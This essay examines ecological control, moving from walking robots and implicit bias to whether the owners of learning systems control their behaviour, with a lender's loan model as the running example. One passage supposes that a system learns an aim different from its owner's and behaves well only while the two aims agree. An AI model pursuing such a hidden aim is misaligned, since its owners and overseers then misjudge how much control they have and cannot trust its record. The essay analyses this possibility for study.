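Ropes and wax take options away. People more often leave every option open and arrange things so that the action they want is easy. Someone who keeps forgetting an umbrella hangs it on the door handle, and a cook sets out ingredients in the order the recipe uses them. Andy Clark describes this as ecological control in "Soft Selves and Ecological Control" (2007). In *The Active Body* (2008), he defines it as reaching a goal by making the most of "robust, reliable sources of relevant order" in the body or the surroundings, without managing every detail.

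Clark's examples of ecological control range from reaching for a coffee mug to organising an office. A person who reaches for a mug decides only to pick it up, and separate brain systems use visual information to steer the arm and shape the grip, mostly outside awareness. Someone who organises an office sets up the room so that later work takes less thought. In the terms used so far, reaching for the mug is direct control and organising the office is indirect. Ecological control can be either, because the term describes how much detail the agent leaves to other processes.

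Clark also believes that a person's mind can extend into notebooks, tools and rooms. Ecological control does not depend on this claim, since someone who rejects it can still rely on a diary.

### Walking robots

Clark illustrates the idea by comparing two kinds of walking robot. Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot of the 2000s, had 26 degrees of freedom, or independent ways for its joints to move, and its computer constantly adjusted every joint angle. Passive-dynamic walkers have no motors and no computer. They descend from nineteenth-century walking toys and consist of rigid parts joined by hinges. They walk down a gentle slope with a surprisingly human gait because the weight and length of their legs make them swing forward like pendulums.

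Passive walking machines get their energy from gravity as they walk down a slope, so they stop on level ground. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) built three robots based on passive designs, at Cornell, Delft and MIT, to find out whether a little power could replace the slope. In the Cornell robot, a spring pushes off from one ankle when the other foot lands, and a small motor then reloads the spring. The hip swings freely, and the knees have only latches.

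Engineers compare walkers of different sizes by their cost of transport:

cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance travelled).

A walker's cost of transport is its power divided by the product of its weight and speed. The Cornell robot weighs about 125 newtons (12.7 kg), walks at 0.4 metres per second and draws 11 watts, so its cost of transport is 11 / (125 × 0.4), or about 0.2. The mechanical cost of transport counts only the work that motors or muscles do at the joints, leaving out the energy used by computers and electronics and the energy lost inside the motors.

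| | Total cost | Mechanical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | at least 0.02 |
| Asimo | 3.2 | 1.6 |

For its weight and the distance it walks, the Cornell robot uses about a sixteenth as much energy as Asimo, while the MIT and Delft robots use more than Asimo. Clark writes that the MIT robot, known as Toddler, cuts power consumption to about a tenth of Asimo's, but Collins and colleagues put its total energy use, for its weight and distance, at more than three times Asimo's. They attribute this to running a powerful computer on a light, slow robot. The Delft robot runs on compressed gas and loses most of its energy when it lowers the gas pressure, so they attach little meaning to its total energy use.

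The figures for mechanical work are better evidence for Clark, since they leave out the energy used by the computer and the gas supply. The Cornell and Delft robots need at most a twentieth of the work that Asimo did. But Asimo's figures are only estimates. In an earlier draft, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004) calculated its total energy use per unit of weight and distance from its weight, battery capacity, reported speed and walking time, then guessed that about half of the energy became work at the joints. Even if that guess is wrong by a factor of two or three, the gap remains large.

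The Cornell robot uses less energy than Asimo but allows less control over its movement. It can only walk forward, and its mechanical design determines its speed and path, whereas Asimo could turn, sidestep and climb stairs. Even when best tuned, the Cornell robot walked in only about 30 per cent of attempts, and most failures came from faulty launches.

Later machines improved on this. *Control based on passive dynamic walking* (Bhounsule, 2017) describes a Cornell robot called Ranger, which corrected its stride once per step and walked 65 kilometres on a single battery charge, with a cost of transport of 0.19. But the paper also reports that three passive-based walkers from Delft could handle a step down of only 1 or 2 per cent of their leg length. A robot that relies on the natural swing of its legs uses little energy on ground that suits that swing, but falls over on other ground.

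The MIT robot became more versatile by learning. As it walked, its program made small random changes to 35 parameters, measured whether the walking improved and adjusted the parameters accordingly. It typically learned to walk on level ground in about ten minutes, or 600 steps. It could then start, stop, steer and adapt to bricks, tiles and carpet. Earlier attempts to teach two-legged robots had needed huge numbers of trials in simulation or some ready-made movements. This robot's body could already walk downhill, so the program had much less to learn.

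### Taking control and exercising it

People also rely on processes that they do not manage step by step, and some of these produce results they would reject. Implicit biases are automatic associations that affect how people judge and treat others, often without their noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) describes Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but may still distrust feedback from women. Many philosophers have concluded that people are not responsible for such biases. Holroyd's *Responsibility for Implicit Bias* traces this view to the idea that the biases operate below conscious reflection and outside the person's control.

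Holroyd and Kelly (2016), in *Implicit Bias, Character and Control*, use Clark's work to argue that people have control over their biases. They distinguish taking ecological control from exercising it. People take ecological control when they decide, on reflection, to shape their surroundings or mental habits so that later actions will go as they want. They exercise it when they act through such surroundings or habits without deliberating. A tennis player takes control by practising and exercises it when returning a fast shot.

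Holroyd and Kelly then describe three ways of controlling a bias. The first is to use external props. Dasgupta and Greenwald found in 2001 that seeing pictures of admired Black people weakened some racial biases, so a person might hang such pictures in their office. An employer worried about bias in hiring can remove from job applications the details that might trigger it.

People can also rehearse an if-then plan, such as "If I see a Black face, I will think 'safe'", until the response becomes automatic. Both methods begin with someone deliberately taking control.

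The third way needs no such decision, because a person's values may already regulate the bias. Moskowitz and Li found in 2011 that people with an active commitment to treating others fairly showed less implicit racial bias, even when a second task occupied their attention, so conscious effort was not the cause. Moskowitz and Li suggest that the goal of fairness automatically blocks competing goals, such as speed, that encourage stereotyping. Holroyd and Kelly conclude that people can exercise ecological control without ever having taken it.

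This can be called control, even though these people never set out to manage a bias, because their goal of treating others fairly helps to produce the fair treatment. Similarly, a considerate person does not need a plan for being considerate.

### Whether a bias belongs to someone's character

Holroyd and Kelly are mainly interested in character. They take an example from the philosopher Lorraine Besser-Jones about two people, Jane and Mark, who look away and cross the street when they see a Black man. Mark believes that Black people are inferior. Jane condemns racism and feels guilty, but cannot stop herself. Most people would think better of Jane than of Mark. Holroyd and Kelly agree, but they think the habit still counts against her, and that someone without the bias would be better in this respect than either Jane or Mark.

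Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can evaluate a person's character traits even though the person has no direct control over them. People become patient or brave through long practice and cannot do so at will.
2. Many ordinary actions and judgments depend on automatic processes over which people have only ecological control, and we evaluate people for these too.
3. People can take or exercise ecological control over their implicit biases.
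4. Implicit biases do not differ from these other automatic processes in any way that would exempt them from evaluation.
5. Implicit biases are therefore open to evaluation as part of a person's character.

Anyone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the conclusion has to find a relevant difference between biases and other automatic processes. Otherwise, Holroyd and Kelly argue, that person would also have to stop evaluating much of what people ordinarily do.

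Holroyd and Kelly later qualify the conclusion. Ecological control is enough only if any other conditions for evaluation also hold, and they disagree about whether a person must know about the bias. Holroyd thinks not, because nobody is aware of every process behind their actions. Kelly thinks some awareness is necessary, but how much depends on the person's role and the information around them. They therefore jointly defend only the narrower claim that lack of control is not a good reason to exclude biases from someone's character.

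The philosopher Neil Levy thinks there is a relevant difference, because biases respond poorly to reasons. The Brains Blog's *Implicit bias and moral responsibility* gives the example of someone who hires a man over a better qualified woman because of implicit attitudes. Such attitudes respond to some reasons but not to whole classes of others. On this view, the process falls well short of the pattern of responses that Fischer and Ravizza require for guidance control.

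Holroyd and Kelly could reply that people can manage a process that does not respond to reasons, as when someone with hay fever keeps the windows shut to sneeze less. But this reply creates a problem for their own conclusion, because hay fever sufferers then have ecological control over their sneezing, yet nobody would call the sneezing part of their character. To be part of someone's character, a process must also be connected to what the person values.

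They suggest that a person's susceptibility to bias, unlike sneezing, depends on the strength of the person's habits and commitments. If they are right, Jane's habit may reveal something about how firmly she holds her values. Their argument therefore depends more on findings like Moskowitz and Li's than on office pictures.

Jonathan Webber raises a different worry, that nobody could counteract all their possible biases about race, age, height, class and so on. Holroyd and Kelly answer that a demanding project can still reflect well on those who attempt it and badly on those who don't. They add that if-then plans and commitments to fairness build lasting habits, so people need not arrange their surroundings against each bias separately, but this second answer works only if the habits do last.

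### What later experiments found

In *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2014), the psychologist Calvin Lai and colleagues compared 17 ways of reducing racial bias, with about 17,000 participants. They measured bias with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort faces and words. People who sort faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words get a score that indicates a preference for White people.

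Eight of the 17 interventions reduced this preference. The effective ones included showing people examples that contradicted the stereotype, repeatedly pairing Black people with positive things, and teaching strategies for overriding bias. Asking participants to consider egalitarian values did not reduce it. This weakens the case that values regulate bias, though thinking about fairness for a few minutes is different from being committed to it.

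Two years later, Lai and colleagues tested whether the effects lasted. *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2016) reports two studies with 6,321 participants and nine interventions, one of them a sham. All nine, including the sham, reduced implicit preferences immediately, so a lower score right after an intervention does not always mean a weaker bias. None had an effect several hours to several days later.

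Part of the difficulty is that the test is noisy. Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), a critical blog post, reports that participants' scores a few days apart in the 2016 research correlated at only 0.22 to 0.30, which means the first score explains 5 to 9 per cent of the variation in the second. Noise alone is unlikely to explain why the effects disappeared, since the same test had detected them earlier. But the noise makes it hard for an individual to tell whether office pictures are working, because one person's score can change a good deal for no apparent reason.

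The fading is less of a problem for props than for rehearsed plans. A picture might work only while it is on the wall, just as a passive walker stops when its slope runs out. Participants in these studies had one brief session, whereas someone who hangs pictures in an office sees them every day. A rehearsed plan, however, should become a habit that works without further support. One session did not produce such a habit, but that may have been too little practice.

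Changing a test score is also only a means to treating people fairly. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. They used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures never tested against each other if other studies link them. The procedures changed implicit measures, but often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.3, the average person who underwent a procedure would show less bias than about 62 per cent of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the procedure had no effect.

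Forscher and colleagues checked the literature for bias and found that even these modest effects may be inflated. The procedures generally produced trivial changes in behaviour, and the researchers found no sign that changes in implicit measures caused them. In Neuroscience News' *Research questions link between unconscious bias and behavior*, Forscher concluded that the research was not ready for application.

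Most of the studies used a single short session, and many of the participants were university students. In Medical Xpress (2019), Lai named both as limitations and suggested that attitudes would shift if encounters that contradict stereotypes became typical. That may be true, but it predicts the effect of a different kind of intervention. So far, pictures and if-then plans look like weak ways of influencing a bias.

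Removing names from job applications largely avoids these problems because it does not try to change the bias. Assessors cannot react to a name they never see, although a school or a hobby may still reveal something about the applicant. An employer who reliably removes such details therefore has a better claim to control how a bias affects decisions. But this method does not help Holroyd and Kelly show that the bias itself belongs to the assessor's character, since it works equally well on people who have no commitment to fairness. It better supports judging people by what they do about a bias once they know of it.

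### Surroundings that other people maintain

An assessor usually cannot decide which details appear on an application, and other people similarly control much of what anyone relies on to act well. In "Procrastination and the Extended Will" (2010), Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson argue that people who finish their work on time often depend less on inner willpower than on supports around them. Some supports are physical, such as a desk without distractions, and others are social, such as deadlines and colleagues who expect a draft. Heath and Anderson call this the extended will. People set up some of these supports themselves, but an employer, a school or a family maintains many of them.

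Manuel Vargas argues in *Building Better Beings* (2013) that people's ability to notice moral considerations and act on them varies with their circumstances. He calls the circumstances that help or hinder this ability a moral ecology. For example, nurses can more easily act on what they notice in a hospital where they can question a surgeon without fear. On Vargas's view, a society that holds people responsible also has reason to maintain conditions in which they can act responsibly.

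In these cases, one person can take ecological control and another can exercise it. Suppose a company's personnel department removes names from applications before the hiring panel reads them. The department arranged this process, and the panel decides through it, perhaps without knowing that the names were removed. If the department stops removing them, the panel's decisions may become less fair even though nobody on the panel has changed. The panel members were judging fairly, but they did not control whether that would continue.

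Whoever maintains the surroundings may also have different aims from the people in them. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till uses the same method as a dieter who keeps fruit on the kitchen table. The manager counts the sweets as a success even though a shopper might find them a hindrance.

Cash (2010) goes further and argues that thought, action and responsibility are fundamentally communal, with individual responsibility only a special case. This usefully corrects the picture of a person resisting temptation alone, but it risks hiding who did what. A particular manager decided to remove the names, and that manager or another could restore them. If the panel's decisions became unfair, it would matter who knew about the change and could have reversed it.

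### What ecological control requires

Someone who relies on a process has ecological control over its result only if the process is reliable, they know enough about how it works, and they can rearrange it. The same conditions would apply to an owner who relies on a trained system.

A process may be reliable in one place but not in another, like a darts player's aim. It also has to produce the outcome that matters. A picture that lowered test scores every day for a year would still fail if it didn't change how anyone treated people.

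Ecological control requires mostly practical knowledge. People can pick up a mug without studying anatomy, but they need to know what will happen if they change the things they can change. Clark describes a running robot called Puppy, which has springs in its legs and aluminium feet that slip slightly on most surfaces. The slipping looked like a fault, but it helped the robot settle into a stable stride. When rubber pads reduced the slipping, the robot began to fall over. Someone who knew every part of the robot could still have made it worse by adding the pads.

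Someone can understand a process well and still be unable to rearrange it. An interviewer may know that names affect their judgment and that hiding them would help, but have to use hiring software that displays them. They can complain to the personnel department, which may not listen, so they have some influence over the process but no control of it. A squash player with a bad backhand has more control. The stroke is too fast to correct during a rally, but the player can book a court and spend the winter changing it.

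## Whether control over oneself carries over to a system that learns

A squash player who spends the winter on a weak backhand is arranging strokes that the same player will make in the spring. A lender that trains a system is arranging decisions that something else will make. One can still argue that the lender controls those decisions:

1. Whoever arranges conditions that reliably produce an intended kind of behaviour controls that behaviour indirectly.
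2. Owners of learned decision systems arrange data, objectives and training environments with a kind of behaviour in view.
3. These arrangements reliably produce it.
4. The fact that the intermediary learns and decides for itself does not cancel the control.
5. Owners therefore control that kind of behaviour indirectly.

The first premise fits what Alston and Shepherd say about control, as long as the arrangements also make a difference to the result. The claim that owners do the arranging is a simplification, since staff and suppliers often share the work. The claim of reliability needs evidence from training experiments. Premise 4 is a philosophical claim. Even if training usually works, control might still end where something else starts to learn and decide.

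### The elevator on the 34th floor

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that an operating manual cannot give users control over a machine that changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through a manual that lists what the machine will do in normal use. The user can then predict its behaviour and is responsible for the results. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

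His best-known example is an office tower whose elevators learn from the traffic in the building. An elevator leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters to suit the building, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented this wait. Even if there is a proof that the system will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time, it doesn't help the executive who missed the meeting.

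Matthias sees this as the result of a long change in programming. A traditional programmer is a coder, who writes every line and can find and correct any mistake. The builder of an expert system writes facts and rules and lets the machine search through them, but anyone can still look up a bad rule and fix it. A neural network has a large table of weights instead of rules, so people have to test it to work out what it has learned.

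In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, and it can keep learning while in use. Test results then go out of date, and some errors are unavoidable because the machine learns by making them. In genetic programming, a process modelled on evolution writes the program. Matthias writes that by this stage the coder has become a "creator of software organisms".

Matthias concludes that the programmer transfers part of the control to the machine's operating environment. An elevator adapts to the people who use it, and the manufacturer can neither predict nor control what they do. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer can make statistical predictions, but he argues that these don't help to settle who is responsible. Even if 97 per cent of elevators performed within 1 per cent of their best, that would not guarantee against errors.

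### What an owner can still arrange

An environment cannot take over control in Shepherd's sense, which requires a plan. The people in an office tower have no shared plan for its elevators, so nobody gains the control that the manufacturer loses. The elevators' behaviour now depends partly on things the manufacturer does not set, and the manufacturer loses less control the more it can arrange those things or allow for them.

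The manufacturer could train the system on simulated buildings and fix its parameters before delivery, so that passengers no longer change them. But the system might then fail to adapt when demand changes. Matthias imagines a week-long conference on one floor, during which a learning system would start to keep idle elevators there.

The manufacturer also chooses the objective. Suppose 200 other people are using the elevators that morning. If the system ignores the 34th floor, each of them waits 30 seconds and the executive waits 1,800. If it sends an elevator up, each of the 201 people waits 40 seconds.

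| | Total wait in seconds | Sum of the squared waits |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the executive waiting | 7,800 | 3,420,000 |
| Send an elevator | 8,040 | 321,600 |

A system that minimises the total wait will leave the executive on the 34th floor even when it works correctly. If the manufacturer had successfully trained it to minimise the squared waits, which count long delays much more heavily, it would have sent an elevator. To choose that objective, the manufacturer only had to foresee that someone would sometimes be waiting on an inconvenient floor, not that this executive would have a meeting. Matthias is right that nobody could have predicted this wait, but the manufacturer could still have prevented it.

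Another of his examples, a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, supports the same reply. Its designers could not know which images it would get wrong, but they built it to miss a cancer very rarely and accepted more false alarms. They had a good deal of control over which kind of mistake would be common, though none over any single diagnosis.

A guarantee against error is too much to ask, since even the best free-throw shooters sometimes miss. But the figure of 97 per cent is still a poor answer to the executive, because it measures the wrong thing. As the table shows, an elevator with the best possible average can still strand someone. The share of passengers who wait more than five minutes would be far more informative. Even a very good figure would leave open the separate question of who, if anyone, is to blame when the rare passenger does get stranded.

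The lender's system is easier to control than the elevators in one respect, because its parameters stay fixed between yearly retrainings and applicants cannot change them by applying. But the lender does not determine whether borrowers repay or how people react to the system. If applicants learn that years in the same job help them get a loan, some will exaggerate, and the next set of records will include their exaggerations. The lender is then like a dieter whose colleagues keep bringing in cake. It has less control than it would have alone, and how much less depends on how often it still succeeds.

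### Managing a belief and making up one's mind

Even an owner who could arrange the whole environment would not be making the system's decisions. Looking at how people control their own minds helps show whether this matters. *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi 2004) distinguishes two ways of controlling a belief. People exercise managerial control, as they do over cars and coffee cups, by deciding how a thing should be and then acting on it to make it so. They exercise evaluative control by making up their minds. Someone who thinks the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes may reconsider when they learn that they must leave at rush hour, and as soon as they reach a new answer, they have a new belief. By contrast, someone who decides to change their shoes must then take the further step of changing them.

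Hieronymi (2010) explains in *Research Overview* that different reasons apply to each kind of control. The fact that a belief would be comforting is no evidence that it is true, so it cannot help anyone make up their mind, but it can be a good reason to manage the belief. In one of Hieronymi's examples, a person cannot sleep because they are worried about whether some friends got home safely through a storm. Wanting to sleep is a reason to telephone the friends, but the reason to believe they are safe is finding them at home.

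Training resembles the telephone call. The lender wants a system that gives good answers, and it acts on the system through records and an objective. Its reasons, such as profit, have nothing to do with whether a particular baker will repay. Its loan officers make up their minds about past applicants when they decide old applications for the training file, but nobody at the lender makes up their mind about the baker.

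Whether the system makes up its own mind about the baker is a harder question, which owners can leave open. If it does not, it is an ordinary object, and people manage those all the time. If it does, training it is like managing another person's beliefs, which Hieronymi thinks people can do quite effectively in the right circumstances. In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2013) argues more generally that an attitude can be a person's own answer to a question and also something that people act on from outside. This allows people to manage themselves and to manipulate one another. If that is right, an intermediary can decide for itself and still be controlled.

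Learning can even add to an owner's control. Hieronymi observes that the features of an object that seem to limit our control over it often make that control possible, since nobody could manage a coffee cup that did not obey the laws of physics. Similarly, the lender cannot make a training program ignore its data. But because the program responds to data in a regular way, the lender can use it to draw distinctions between applicants that none of its staff could write down as rules.

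The lender lacks a form of control over the system that people have over their own beliefs. The person who telephones during the storm is managing a belief, but can also doubt what they hear and make up their own mind. The lender can only manage the system. A loan officer may overrule the system's refusal to lend to the baker, but this replaces the system's answer with the officer's and leaves the parameters unchanged.

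The difference affects whether it makes sense to ask for someone's reasons. Hieronymi points out that people are responsible for their dog's misbehaviour because the dog is theirs to manage, but that it makes no sense to ask for their reasons for the misbehaviour unless they trained the dog to misbehave on cue and then gave the cue. The lender is normally in the position of the ordinary dog owner when asked why it refused the baker. It can report what the system relied on and explain why it trained the system as it did, but it had no reason of its own for this refusal. It would have had one if it had trained the system to refuse bakers.

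### Diana and Ernie

Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele that shows how far this kind of management could go. Diana is a supremely intelligent being in a deterministic universe, where the present state of things and the laws of nature fix everything that will happen. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. She has worked out that the egg will grow into a man called Ernie, who in thirty years will deliberate rationally, conclude that a certain action is best, and perform it, bringing about the event.

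Philosophers mostly use the case to ask whether Ernie acts freely, but for owners the useful question is what Diana controls. She seems to control whether the event happens, even though she does nothing to Ernie after creating him and he deliberates for himself. His deliberation is how she gets the result. If an intermediary's own deliberation were enough to remove control, Diana would not control the event, which is hard to believe.

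Garnett also considers a version of the case in which Diana could fail. The universe is not deterministic, and she knows only that Ernie will very probably do what she wants. He does it, and Garnett holds that she has still brought it about, because people can succeed at things without being infallible.

That seems right for one action, but probabilities matter more when there are many. Suppose Diana has plans for 1,000 of Ernie's decisions and a 99 per cent chance of getting each one, independently of the others. The chance that all of them go as planned is

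0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. But the chance that at least 980 go as planned is about 99.8 per cent. She has a great deal of control over how Ernie generally decides and almost none over the complete list. The elevator manufacturer is in much the same position, and it would be odd to describe Diana as having lost control.

An owner should be more cautious than this calculation suggests, because the lender's failures are unlikely to be independent. The lender uses the same parameters for every applicant, so a flaw that harms one baker will probably harm others like her. In the extreme case, the expected number of good decisions is still 990, but there is a 99 per cent chance that all 1,000 are good and a 1 per cent chance that all are bad.

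Garnett also proposes measuring how far one person is subject to another's will by how strongly the person would reject the other's intention, how much the influence raises the probability of the intended act, and how specific the intention is. The last two also measure the manipulator's control. For instance, someone who gets a person to stay in their room controls them more than someone who only gets them to stay in the country. A lender that keeps defaults below 5 per cent has the less specific kind of control, since many different sets of decisions would meet that target.

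Diana has several advantages over an owner. She knows exactly what she has made, everything Ernie will encounter and all the laws that govern how he will respond, and she can calculate what he will do. The lender has only the first advantage, because it can print out every parameter. It does not know who will apply next year, and it cannot work out from the parameters how the system will treat every kind of applicant. But it can test the system on thousands of invented applications before release and start again if it dislikes the results.

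People without Diana's foresight usually have to control others by making them rigid. Garnett compares two imaginary schools. Indoctrination High teaches beliefs that no new evidence can shake, so its teachers can be almost certain how former pupils will act. Enlightened College teaches its pupils to question what they learn, so its teachers cannot reliably predict what they will conclude. Diana does not need to make Ernie rigid, because she can foresee how he will change his mind.

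Owners are in the same position as the teachers. If the lender wants particular decisions, it should fix the parameters and restrict what the system may do. If it wants estimates that match each applicant's real chance of repaying, it can allow more learning, just as Enlightened College wants its pupils to believe whatever turns out to be true. Continued learning therefore threatens control more when the owner's intention is more specific.

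### An intermediary with other aims

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, discusses causal chains that run from one agent's intention through another's intentional action. In a case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist can read a man's intentions from his brain and, on one occasion, decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses that will carry them out. The man's body moves as he intended. Buckareff, like John Bishop, denies that the man has acted, because it was up to the neurophysiologist whether and how the man's body moved.

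Buckareff contrasts this with a reliable implant that replaces damaged pathways in someone's brain and lets that person make decisions. The implant does not undermine the person's agency, because it has no intentions and does only what the damaged pathways used to do.

A learned system might resemble either the implant or the neurophysiologist. If it resembles the implant, there is no objection to the owners' argument. If it resembles the neurophysiologist, the objection is weaker than it first appears, because Bishop's complaint is that the man has "at best, only indirect control" over his body, and the argument claims only indirect control for owners. A lender can control how many refusals there are without performing each one as a bodily action of its own.

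The words "at best" still matter. Bishop adds that the movement remains up to the neurophysiologist even if he adopts a general policy of doing whatever the man intends. The neurophysiologist might drop the policy tomorrow. The man may succeed every time while the policy lasts, but this shows little about what would happen if the neurophysiologist had a reason to stop.

Similarly, a system might learn an aim that differs from its owner's and behave well as long as both aims lead to the same decisions. Anyone judging by its record over that period would overestimate the owner's control, so Shepherd's set of circumstances has to include some in which the aims conflict. If the system still does what the owner intends in those circumstances, the owner has control, even though the system decides for itself. Otherwise, the system is unreliable, and the owner lacks control wherever the aims conflict.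 Premise 4 therefore still holds, but the possibility of conflicting aims makes reliability harder to establish.

### Meaningful human control

So far the argument has concerned only whether owners can get the behaviour they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what kind of control would also keep people responsible for what autonomous systems do. They call it meaningful human control and set out two necessary conditions for it.

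Under the tracking condition, a system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the people and the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine Fischer and Ravizza's idea of responding to reasons with the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. They illustrate the condition with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The program did very well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the right property, it would have to recognise each animal against many backgrounds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that systems make mistakes, so in practice someone has to decide how much reliability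 is enough for a given purpose.

A postcode could mislead the lender's system in the same way as the snow. Suppose many past defaults came from one town where a factory had closed. A system that relied heavily on postcodes would do well on the loans that the lender kept for testing, because they include borrowers from the same town. It might also refuse a baker there who has never missed a payment. The lender's postcode test can reveal this if staff also do the reverse, changing the baker's finances while keeping her postcode the same. If changing the postcode changes the decision but changing the finances barely affects the estimate, the system is relying on the wrong information.

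Applying the test requires first deciding whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this depends on the case, and the people in control may have bad reasons. A lender that wanted to exclude the town could have meaningful control over a system that did so. But if the relevant reasons include the public's interest in equal treatment, the same system does not meet the condition.

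Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control in the morally relevant sense can be distant in space and time, so they disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who think a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Control can also work through the surroundings. They suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if it had a lane to itself. Similarly, the lender could use the system only in towns it knows and send applications from the new region to loan officers. This ecological control is a further reply to Matthias, because an owner often has some choice about the environment in which a system operates.

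Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's other condition, which they call tracing, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it. "Human-understanding condition" is a clearer name, because philosophers generally use "tracing" for grounding responsibility in an earlier choice, as when a drunk driver is to blame for having decided to drink.

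An organisation can fail this condition even if its staff together know everything they need to. In a military example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the lender, an analyst might know that the penalty for unequal treatment usually failed with applicants in the new region, but assume deciding on release is someone else's job. The head of lending approves the release and expects to answer for it, but has heard only about the good results among familiar applicants. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody is likely to stop the release.

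Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts both conditions to scientific research and treats control as a matter of degree. The paper's version of the human-understanding condition is more demanding, because scientists must be able to explain in the terms of their own field how a result came about. Psychiatrists can do this more easily if they choose the measurements a system uses, such as cortical thickness, than if the system constructs its own from raw brain images. Ratti rejects the philosopher Paul Humphreys's view that machine learning pushes scientists out of the research process, arguing that they can keep meaningful control over other important parts of it.

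The lender's staff could meet the less demanding standard by testing the system thoroughly, without knowing how it reaches its estimates. But they might want to know, because testing can miss problems like the one in the case of the wolves. No matter how many photographs with the usual backgrounds were tested, the results would not have revealed that the program relied on snow. Someone who knew that it did could have predicted where it would fail.

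People can also lose their understanding of a system that has not changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more than is in the tank. A crew that knows about the error can rely on the gauge, but a new crew that does not know about it cannot. Similarly, the lender's analyst may have learned to distrust the system's estimates for people who have just changed jobs. If the analyst leaves without telling anyone about this problem, the lender will lose some control over its decisions.

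## How data, objectives and training environments determine what is learned

Owners shape what a system learns mainly through its data, its objective and its training environment. Researchers have studied how much someone could achieve by changing each of these, mostly in systems far simpler than today's large models. Their results are evidence about whether an owner's choices reliably produce the behaviour the owner intends. The owner is in the best position when they know exactly how the system learns.

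### Choosing the examples

Machine teaching reverses machine learning by starting with a rule and looking for data that will produce it. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, imagines a teacher who knows the rule she wants a student to learn and exactly how the student learns from examples. The student may be a computer program. The teacher has to find the best training set for that rule, which is usually the smallest.

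Suppose Steve has to divide the numbers between 0 and 1 into low and high, and the correct threshold is 0.5. He will pick a threshold that fits all his examples, but it could be any that does. If Tina shows him 0.49 labelled "low" and 0.51 labelled "high", his threshold must fall between them, so it will be within 0.01 of the correct one. She still needs only two examples, 0.499 and 0.501, to guarantee ten times the precision.

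Random examples are much less efficient. To guarantee the same precision, at least one has to fall between 0.49 and 0.5 and at least one between 0.5 and 0.51. Each example has a 1 per cent chance of landing in each gap, so Steve would need 150 examples on average, and about 370 for a 95 per cent chance of success. If he could choose which numbers to have labelled, he could halve the remaining range with each question and would need only seven questions. To get within a distance ε of the threshold, a teacher who knows it needs two examples however small ε is, while the number of random examples grows in proportion to 1/ε and the number of questions in proportion to log(1/ε).

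The advantage can be smaller when the teacher has only an approximate idea of how the student learns. Zhu reports an experiment in which people learned a threshold of 0.5, some from random examples and others from a set designed using a psychological model of memory. On a later test, those given the designed set were 72.5 per cent accurate, compared with 69.8 per cent for those given random examples.

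The lender could teach its system a cut-off on debts with two examples, but writing the cut-off into a program would be simpler. Examples are more useful when people know what they want but cannot state it as a rule. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who can point to good examples of the information they want from web documents, but could not specify the program that would extract it. Similarly, the lender's experienced loan officers can choose informative applications for the training file, but they cannot calculate the ideal file as Tina does, because her calculation starts from the exact rule.

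### When the teacher does not know the learner

Even a teacher who knows the rule exactly can fail by misjudging the student. Zhu and colleagues show this with students who learn a straight line through zero, y = θx, where θ is the slope. Suppose the correct slope is 2. A student who uses ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, learns it from the single example x = 1, y = 2. Another student uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on steep slopes with a strength of λ. From one example, this student learns the slope

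xy / (x² + λ).

With λ = 1, the same example produces a slope of 1, half the correct value. The teacher can compensate by claiming that y = 4, which gives 4 / 2 = 2. But if λ is really 3, the adjusted example gives a slope of 1 again.

The corrected lesson also contains a false label, because the true value of y is 2. A teacher who gives only true labels can instead repeat the correctly labelled example. With 99 copies, the student learns a slope of 198 / (99 + λ), which is 1.98 if λ is 1 and 1.94 if λ is 3. A large, correctly labelled data set can therefore make up for much of what the teacher doesn't know about the learner, which helps the lender with its 200,000 loans.

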